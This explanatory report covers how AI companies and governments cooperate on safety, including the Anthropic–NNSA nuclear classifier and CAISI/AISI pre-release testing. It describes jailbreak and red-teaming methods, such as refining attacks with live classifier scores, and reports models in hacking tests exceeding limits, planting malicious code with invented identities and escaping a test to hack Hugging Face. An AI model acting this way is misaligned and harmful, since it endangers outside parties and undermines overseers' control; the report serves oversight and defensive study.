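# How AI companies and governments work together on AI safety

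## What AI companies and governments each bring

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or behaviour its makers did not intend. Companies and governments each have part of what this requires. A small number of companies build the most capable AI models and employ most of the people who understand them. Governments write laws, hold classified information about weapons and foreign spies, and can get many organisations to work on one problem. Since 2023, companies and governments have tried several ways of working together, mainly in the United States and Europe.

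Most of these arrangements concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a thief could use it without the developer's filters. Safeguards are the filters, training and monitoring used to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers check them by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail or misbehave, for instance by presenting a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a novel. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) reported in *Our fourth progress report* (2024) that even basic tricks got past the safeguards of publicly available models it tested in April 2024.

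### Why officials lack an inside view

Governments developed nuclear weapons themselves, so officials could follow their progress from the inside, but private companies build today's most advanced AI. The reporter Harry Booth drew this contrast in TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024), a profile of a British entrepreneur who has held several government posts. Clifford told Booth that states had long had established channels for talking to one another, but before 2023 had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

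Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry alone produced 87 and academia produced one. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a census, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. Officials also can't rely on what the companies publish to understand these models. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basics such as size and training time for several of their largest systems.

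### What companies hold

Only the developer can give others access to a model before its release. A government that wants to test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon therefore needs the company's permission or a law requiring access. In 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the British government "deep model access" for such tests, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team that was to run them.

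Companies also have staff who know, from testing earlier models, where to look for problems in new ones. Few people have this experience. The Taskforce worked with one of them, Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex and then led the joint work with the Taskforce at the security firm Trail of Bits.

Computing power is the most expensive item. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of some 17 million Nvidia H100 chips. Much of that growth comes from the large cloud companies' new data centres.

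Companies also have usage data, the record of what people ask a model and what it answers. A company can use it to see which harmful requests people make in practice and which ones get past the safeguards, while outsiders have to guess. According to *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Microsoft have agreed to study how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts, a subject that is hard to study without such records.

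### What governments hold

Classified knowledge is the government resource that is hardest for companies to replace. An AI company's engineers cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is dangerous, because the correct answer is secret. They also know less than intelligence agencies about who is trying to break into the company's systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle, and they want governments to share classified intelligence about them.

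Public money matters most where no company expects a return. The British government has invested £1.5 billion in computing capacity for government and academic researchers. Gekker and colleagues want governments to invest in security measures that a company cannot justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the firm could profit if governments took their advice. The gap they describe is still plausible, because the damage from stolen model weights would fall on many people besides the company's shareholders.

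Governments can also bring countries and companies together to make joint commitments, on a scale that a company probably could not. In November 2023, Britain hosted ministers and technology executives at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks, and nine companies agreed to give government institutes access to models for testing before release, as TIME reported.

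That leaves law, permits and procurement (the government's own buying). The American push for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 used all three at once.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US Departments of Defense and of Health and Human Services announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The goal was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the departments had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

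Vaccine makers normally go one step at a time, because each stage of testing is costly and may show that the next is pointless. Warp Speed paid them to start large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would bear much of the loss. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), Moderna received a $430 million award in April 2020 for trials and other development, and a $1.2 billion contract in August for 100 million doses. The contract paid out as Moderna reached set milestones, whether or not the regulator had yet authorised the vaccine. Officials spread the risk over six vaccines and three underlying technologies, and wrote in rights to cancel. Some of the vaccines progressed slowly. Sanofi, which held an award worth $1.8 billion, had not begun its final-stage trial by late March 2021.

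The companies supplied the vaccine designs, trials and manufacturing knowledge, and they kept their intellectual property. Officials could see batch records and quality data but not the formulas. The roles overlapped somewhat, since government scientists had contributed to Moderna's vaccine.

Much of the government's help was not financial. By December 2020, officials had given priority to 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which lets federal agencies require suppliers to fill their orders first. Army engineers helped manufacturers obtain state and local permits, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. But officials told GAO that the priority orders were beginning to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

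Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine. It agreed only to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable as the doses arrived and only once the regulator had authorised the vaccine. Unlike the other five companies, Pfizer did not let officials into its factories. The other five also agreed to license their vaccines to another manufacturer if they chose to stop production. Defense officials could not get Pfizer to accept that clause, which they attributed to the government's lack of involvement in developing the vaccine.

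Pfizer's vaccine was nonetheless the first to win authorisation, on 11 December 2020, a week ahead of Moderna's. That was seven months after the launch of Warp Speed and less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. BioCentury, a trade publication, recalled that critics had pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years. But Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times too many. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021 and 226 million by 29 March.

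Pfizer came first without development funding, so Warp Speed does not fully explain the speed, although a guaranteed order of that size may well have helped. Pfizer is probably the better comparison for AI, because frontier developers raise their own capital. A government that has not funded the work has little to bargain with when it asks for access to a company's operations. It has to rely on the company's goodwill, on something else the company wants, or on law.

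### The Frontier AI Taskforce

In 2023 the UK government set up the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on its Vaccine Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. The chair, technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The vaccine programmes were there to buy a product, while the AI taskforce was there to bring the companies' kind of knowledge into government. Officials would then be able to test models themselves instead of letting developers mark "their own homework", as Hogarth put it.

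In June 2023, the department that housed the Taskforce employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and several research groups. Hogarth (2023) reported that the total had reached 150 years by the end of October. These figures show that a government could hire such people quickly, even while companies were competing hard for them. But total years of experience is a crude measure of a team, and it cannot show whether the recruits would find anything that the developers had missed.

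The advisory board brought together people from intelligence and AI safety research, two fields that rarely had contact with each other. Its members included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Paul Christiano, who had previously run a safety research team at OpenAI.

The Taskforce became AISI in November 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one frontier model before release, though Hogarth did not name the model when he announced this. The government had built the skill to test models, but it relied on companies' promises to provide them because no British law required companies to do so.

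### From loose to tight

Collaboration between AI companies and governments can take seven forms, from the loosest to the tightest. They differ mainly in what binds the parties, and promises are one of several things that can.

- Consultation: officials ask and companies answer. Nothing binds either side. Clifford's first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms were a channel of this sort.
- Public pledges: a company announces what it will do, as nine did at Bletchley. Its reputation is the only security.
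- Testing agreements: a signed document sets out the terms on which a government body may examine models. Companies choose whether to sign, and the terms can move with politics. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.
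- Jointly built safeguards: government experts help a company to find and repair weaknesses. This too is usually voluntary, and it lasts as long as each side has something the other needs. AISI does such work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes the exchange in the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*: governments learn about the risks, and developers get more secure systems.
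- Contracts: one side pays, the other delivers, and a court can enforce the terms. Moderna's is an example.
- Co-regulation: a law sets the duties and industry helps to write the detailed rules for meeting them. The law binds every company within its scope, including those that stayed away from the drafting.
- Jointly owned projects: both sides put in money, staff or equipment and share control of the result under a founding agreement or statute. In frontier AI this exists mostly as proposals. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, goes part of the way. OpenAI has put in about £5.6 million of a total of over £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), but a government institute runs it.

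Company and government engineers who voluntarily repair a safeguard together may show each other far more than a regulator sees, so a more binding relationship does not always lead to more shared knowledge.

Four questions help in assessing any such arrangement. The first is what each side contributed, since an arrangement in which one party brings only its name is unlikely to achieve much. The second is what bound them, and whether it would have held if one side had wanted to leave. The third is what they made public. AISI's announcement of its work with Microsoft, for instance, lists the subjects of research but not the terms, so an outsider cannot tell which models the testers will see or how early. The fourth is what the arrangement achieved. Warp Speed had a target of 300 million doses, which auditors could count. Nobody has a comparable count for AI safety, where success often means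 that something did not happen.

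## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had built a classifier, an automated system that sorts content into categories, to identify conversations in which someone may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. The NNSA, part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. It contributed secret knowledge of nuclear weapons, and Anthropic contributed its Claude models and the engineers to build the classifier.

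### From red-teaming to a list of warning signs

The partnership began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help build weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) gave the first public account that November. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The setting presumably mattered because a weapons specialist's questions can themselves reveal secrets. The testers later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

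Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders do not know whether Claude ever produced anything dangerous. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would continue under the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, but this one did, at least at first.

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and NNSA began working to reduce the risk as well as measure it. NNSA used its testers' findings to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that screens conversations in real time, much as a spam filter screens email.

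### Testing without sharing secrets or user data

American nuclear secrecy law is unusually broad. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the work, and the Atomic Energy Act made it illegal to distribute. An AI company that wrote its own answer key for questions about bomb design might therefore create a classified document by accident.

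A company working alone has to leave gaps in its tests. OpenAI used no classified information when it evaluated its o1 model in 2024. It concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but said it could not assess certain steps in the process. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy.

Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations, so NNSA could not read a sample of real chats and mark the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, finding a way for a security agency and a private company to work together despite these limits on sharing information was harder than the engineering.

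The two sides solved the problem with synthetic (invented) prompts. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, each labeled concerning or benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* put the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the classifier's scores against the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier based on the agency's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

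This method let NNSA's specialists correct the classifier without explaining the physics behind their corrections or seeing customers' conversations. It could also work wherever experts can recognise a dangerous question but may not say why it is dangerous. Its weakness is that Anthropic cannot know which indicators NNSA left out because they were too secret to share, and NNSA cannot know how closely the invented prompts resemble what people really type.

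### What 300 prompts can show

In the test, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, passed the other 5.2% as benign, and flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the 5.2% as benign prompts labelled harmful, then corrected the mistake.

Anthropic does not say how many of the prompts were benign, but the percentages imply an answer. Every error was a missed harmful prompt. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then 5.2% of *h* must equal the overall error rate of 3.8%:

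0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were harmful. Out of 300, that leaves only about 80 benign ones.

Eighty benign prompts is a small sample for concluding that false alarms are rare. If the classifier's true false-positive rate were 3.7%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.963^80) of flagging none of them. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only false-positive rates above about 3.7%.

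That upper limit matters because harmful conversations are rare. In a hypothetical case where ten conversations in a million are harmful, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them at the detection rate in the test. Its usefulness would depend on how many harmless conversations it also flagged.

| True false-positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are real |
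|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |

The top row is a worst case and is probably much too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole. Most people ask about subjects other than nuclear technology, and a classifier that wrongly flags a question about reactor fuel is unlikely to flag a recipe. But the test results don't establish which of the three rows is right. To show that the false-positive rate was as low as one in 100,000, Anthropic would have needed to test roughly 300,000 benign prompts without an error.

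The announcement's headline figure, 96% accuracy, is even less informative. In the example above, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, even though it would detect nothing.

The test may also not have been fully independent. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier. Anthropic does not say whether it kept the test prompts separate while refining the system. If it did not, the published figures probably overstate how well the classifier works.

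### Results on real conversations

Anthropic deployed the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic says this happened because its synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while real conversations often fall somewhere in between.

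A second safeguard, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these mistakes. An automated system reviews many flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that the wrongly flagged ones were harmless. A step like this could make even a high false-positive rate tolerable. If it cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms, the 37,000 in the worst case would fall to 370, few enough for a small team to read. Anthropic has not published the actual proportion or how often the second step wrongly clears harmful conversations.

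As evidence that the classifier catches concerning prompts in real use, Anthropic reports that it flagged the company's own red-teamers, who were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was on. This is more convincing than a staged demonstration because the testers had not written their prompts with this classifier in mind. But they had little reason to hide what they were doing, while a person who wanted a weapon might spread the questions over several accounts or present them as coursework. Anthropic does not describe any such attempt, whether caught or missed.

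NNSA's check covered only the synthetic prompts. The public has to rely on Anthropic's account of how the classifier performs on real conversations, which gives no figures because Anthropic still needed to protect users' data after the testing ended.

### Khlaaf's criticisms

Heidy Khlaaf doubts that there was much for the classifier to catch. She has a background in nuclear safety, previously worked with Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), a WIRED article, reports her view that the project was security theatre. On its website, the institute summarises her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf considers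 it an unproven assumption that models will acquire dangerous nuclear abilities without such data. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is preparing for risks that future models may pose.

The Phillips case counts against the strongest version of Khlaaf's argument. A student with no access to secrets produced something the government decided to classify, and language models are good at putting scattered public information together. They have also become much better at science since NNSA began its tests. Even so, building a bomb takes much more than a good design. The nuclear experts consulted for the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) saw getting suitable nuclear material as the main obstacle, rather than a lack of knowledge.

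NNSA's test results might settle much of this disagreement, but they remain secret. The agency later helped build a classifier, which suggests that its staff saw something worth guarding against. This is weak evidence, because an agency whose job is to prevent nuclear proliferation might reasonably take precautions against a danger it had not yet observed.

Khlaaf also worries about lightly regulated private companies gaining access to sensitive government data. NNSA seems to have kept that access narrow in this project. Anthropic's model went into the government's secure environment, and the company received a list that NNSA had prepared for sharing. The concern would be more serious in a partnership where company engineers worked directly with weapons data.

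### Whether other companies followed

Anthropic hoped the project would become a blueprint for any developer willing to work with NNSA. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

No other company appears to have announced adopting such a classifier. The Forum's January 2026 update only briefly mentions classifiers as one safeguard that developers could use, with a link to Anthropic's account, and doesn't report that any other member has adopted one.

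For its own nuclear work, the Forum held a series of workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. Experts at the workshops warned that progress on AI and nuclear weapons was difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information, so the Forum decided to focus on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities instead. It found that secrecy was a barrier there too, since many details of how facilities protect themselves are sensitive or classified. One of its aims for future work is to design tests that don't need such information.

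Some companies may have adopted Anthropic's method quietly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group releases material on this subject only after careful expert review, because publishing on nuclear threats can itself be hazardous. Still, calling the method easy to adopt was probably optimistic. Any competent AI company could build the software, but repeating the whole process would also require a suitable list of indicators and NNSA specialists with time to check the results, which Anthropic could not promise on the agency's behalf.

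### After Anthropic fell out with the government

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses of Claude led President Trump to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The following week, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy, NNSA's parent agency, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's products, as Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Anthropic sued three days after that report, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the Department of Energy among the defendants.

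A federal judge later blocked the ban, CBS News reported in July (*Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions on some of its most powerful Claude AI models*). The ruling allowed agencies to use Claude again but did not require NNSA to resume a voluntary partnership. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the work continued.

NNSA remains interested in working with industry. Its head, Brandon Williams, said at an Amazon conference in mid-2026 that the government could no longer set the pace in AI, and that agencies that closed themselves off would fall behind. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports these remarks and describes a secure cloud system for classified nuclear data, built with Amazon, but does not mention the classifier. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) published short summaries of its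 safety tests for two new models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The summaries discuss chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. This omission proves little because they cover only selected tests.

Anthropic can keep the classifier running without the government's help because it already has the indicators, but keeping them current is harder. NNSA's staff drew up the indicators after a year of testing Claude models from 2024, which were far less capable than today's models. If the partnership has lapsed, Anthropic has no obvious way to learn from the agency which new indicators to add.

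## Government testing of AI models before release

NNSA worked with one company on one kind of weapon. Two civilian bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, test models from several companies for a wider range of dangers, including hacking and biological weapons, and try to do so before release. Companies take part voluntarily, so the testers need to stay on good terms with the firms they examine and, since 2026, with the White House.

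### From promises to signed agreements

The British institute, AISI, came first. In its 2023 founding document, the UK government argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security. Companies had promised at the Bletchley summit to give access to their models, but not all of them did so promptly. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, a House of Commons committee reported in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and it wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. Haven (2024) wrote in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their promise by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared anything before launch.

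The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that is usually not legally binding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the main terms, which were access to major new models before and after their release and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

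The full agreements are not public. Haven pointed out that the announcement set no consequences for a company that ignored a test result and did not define which results would call for action.

The American institute grew out of an executive order by President Biden. In June 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It kept testing AI models under Trump and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Observers had expected the new administration to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development.

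On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The announcement does not make clear how many took place early enough to affect a launch.

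AISI has its own arrangements with the major developers. Its partnership with Microsoft covers methods for measuring dangerous capabilities and testing the safeguards meant to contain them, as well as the research on sensitive conversations, according to the AI Security Institute. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

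### How a test runs

Officials could test a finished chatbot without anyone's permission, simply by opening an account. The agreements give them access to things that customers never see. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet put into use
- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
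- internal documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses it already knew about and exactly which requests it prohibited
- the live scores that its classifiers gave to the testers' messages

If a model refuses to answer a question, such as how to grow a virus, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. They therefore measure ability using models with safeguards reduced or removed, which NIST says developers frequently supply to CAISI. These models also help testers evaluate the safeguards themselves. Anthropic describes testers developing an attack against an unprotected model and then refining it against progressively better protected ones.

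Live scores speed up that refinement because they show testers how close a failed attempt came, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only whether a message got through.

OpenAI gave AISI similar access in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It let the testers read the reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts, because that system would soon have banned the testers for repeatedly trying to break safeguards.

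Governments contribute mostly specialist knowledge. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, in one of the few tests for which they published detailed results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says that staff from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American hacking tests. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

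The institutes used three methods. They gave o1 sets of questions. Another model usually graded the answers, and a human expert then checked them. They also had o1 work as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps until it succeeded or reached a limit. Finally, scientists watched o1 work to judge its strengths and weaknesses. To interpret the scores, the institutes ran the same tests on four slightly older models.

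| Test | Institute | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

o1 beat all the older models on the American institute's hacking challenges but trailed the best of them on the British institute's. Its lead on the American challenges was four out of 40, so chance could explain some of it, although o1 solved three cryptography problems that no other model did. The tested version also had trouble using software tools. The institutes worked around this, but warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. Tests this coarse might easily miss a small improvement in ability, though they could detect a large one.

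Models have improved so much since then that it is now hard to design a difficult enough test. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results of the test's first use, on two OpenAI models. Both models broke in, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what a customer could do with them. AISI nonetheless regards the result as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

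### Other agencies and classified tests

Expertise on dangerous technologies is spread across the American government. The Energy Department knows about nuclear weapons, the NSA about hacking, and the health agencies about disease. In November 2024 the American institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring this expertise together. The Commerce Department named experts from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among its first members, and by May 2026 the taskforce included more than ten agencies. According to MeriTalk, its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

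CAISI chairs the taskforce and acts as a hub for the government's testing of models, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March. Through the taskforce, experts from other agencies can join an evaluation or comment on it. Companies therefore don't have to negotiate with each agency separately, and agencies without AI engineers can get their questions tested.

The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but officials have not described these tests publicly. Such tests could cover what OpenAI had to leave out of its own nuclear evaluation of o1. The published results of the joint government test did not fill that gap, because they covered only hacking, biology and software. In principle, because the Energy Department is on the taskforce, every company with a CAISI agreement now has a way to get the kind of help that Anthropic arranged with NNSA.

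The developer usually learns the results well before the public does. The two institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before the model's release on 5 December 2024. They published a summary on 18 December, but the British institute withheld its findings on biology from it.

### What the testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of about a year of work with the two institutes. Each company was describing tests of its own products and chose what to include.

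At Anthropic, the testers focused on Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for catching jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. The testers examined several versions of the classifiers, including some that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found several ways to get harmful material past them. Anthropic says it patched some weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that automatically improves attacks, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working on its response to this finding when it published its account.

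OpenAI had separate projects with each institute. CAISI looked at ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way around those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

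AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers or correcting how it enforced its rules. Testing the whole product, not only the model, was especially useful because it exposed settings that let harmful content in or out unchecked.

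Anthropic concluded that deeper access let the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, because they could target likely weak points instead of searching blindly. It also found that repeated testing uncovered more complex problems than a single evaluation would, since outsiders need time to learn how a system works. Anthropic was in touch with the testers every day at critical stages. OpenAI likewise concluded that ongoing work could be more useful than one-off tests before a launch.

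These lessons are plausible and fit what each company reports, but they also suit a company that would rather have government experts as collaborators than inspectors. The two institutes supported the companies' accounts only in general terms. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute did much the same, adding that non-public information about the safeguards had helped its evaluations.

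### Whether the testing makes models safer

Outside testing fairly clearly helps companies fix individual flaws. After ChatGPT Agent was released, an outside team found a way to hijack it, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its customers were better protected afterwards.

It is harder to say how much the testing strengthened the safeguards as a whole, because neither OpenAI nor AISI published before-and-after measurements, such as the number of hours a skilled team needed to find a jailbreak in May 2025 and again in August. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the full system became substantially stronger over that summer. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak needed sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings, probably enough to get banned. This protection is useful even though the safeguards can still be broken.

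OpenAI might also have found some of the flaws without government help, since its other safeguard tests took more than 5,000 hours. OpenAI says AISI's special access helped it find some failures that real attackers would have had much more trouble finding. The number of vulnerability reports therefore probably overstates how many attacks the work prevented.

There is little outside evidence of the testing's effect. In CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, said that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release and that GPT-5 had many more guardrails than GPT-4. AISI had helped to test GPT-5's safeguards, but OpenAI had been improving its models in many other ways.

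Testing in 2025 dealt mainly with people who misuse AI, but in 2026 testers also had to deal with models that did harmful things nobody had asked for. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during AISI's hacking tests that summer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and disabled the developer's hacking safeguards. The test put outsiders at risk, but a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm.

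Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed. It paused some external hacking evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. In its later simulations, the next model, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that these simulations do not predict how a model will behave in the real world. AISI's discovery may have contributed to the improvement, but Anthropic also had other reasons to act because its own tests had led to similar break-ins.

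### No power to stop a release

Neither institute can block a model. No statute established CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rewrite its duties, as Lutnick did. An executive order of June 2026 set up a new review framework but did not make CAISI a regulator.

For example, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack systems outside the limits of a hacking exercise. This time AISI simulated the entire scenario, so no real systems were at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked systems outside the limits more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released it anyway, and AISI published the finding on 28 September.

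OpenAI's decision was not necessarily reckless, because AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block this sort of activity to see what the model would attempt without them. But OpenAI had the final say on how much reassurance those classifiers offered, and AISI could only advise.

Some politicians doubt that this is enough. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an incident in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements.

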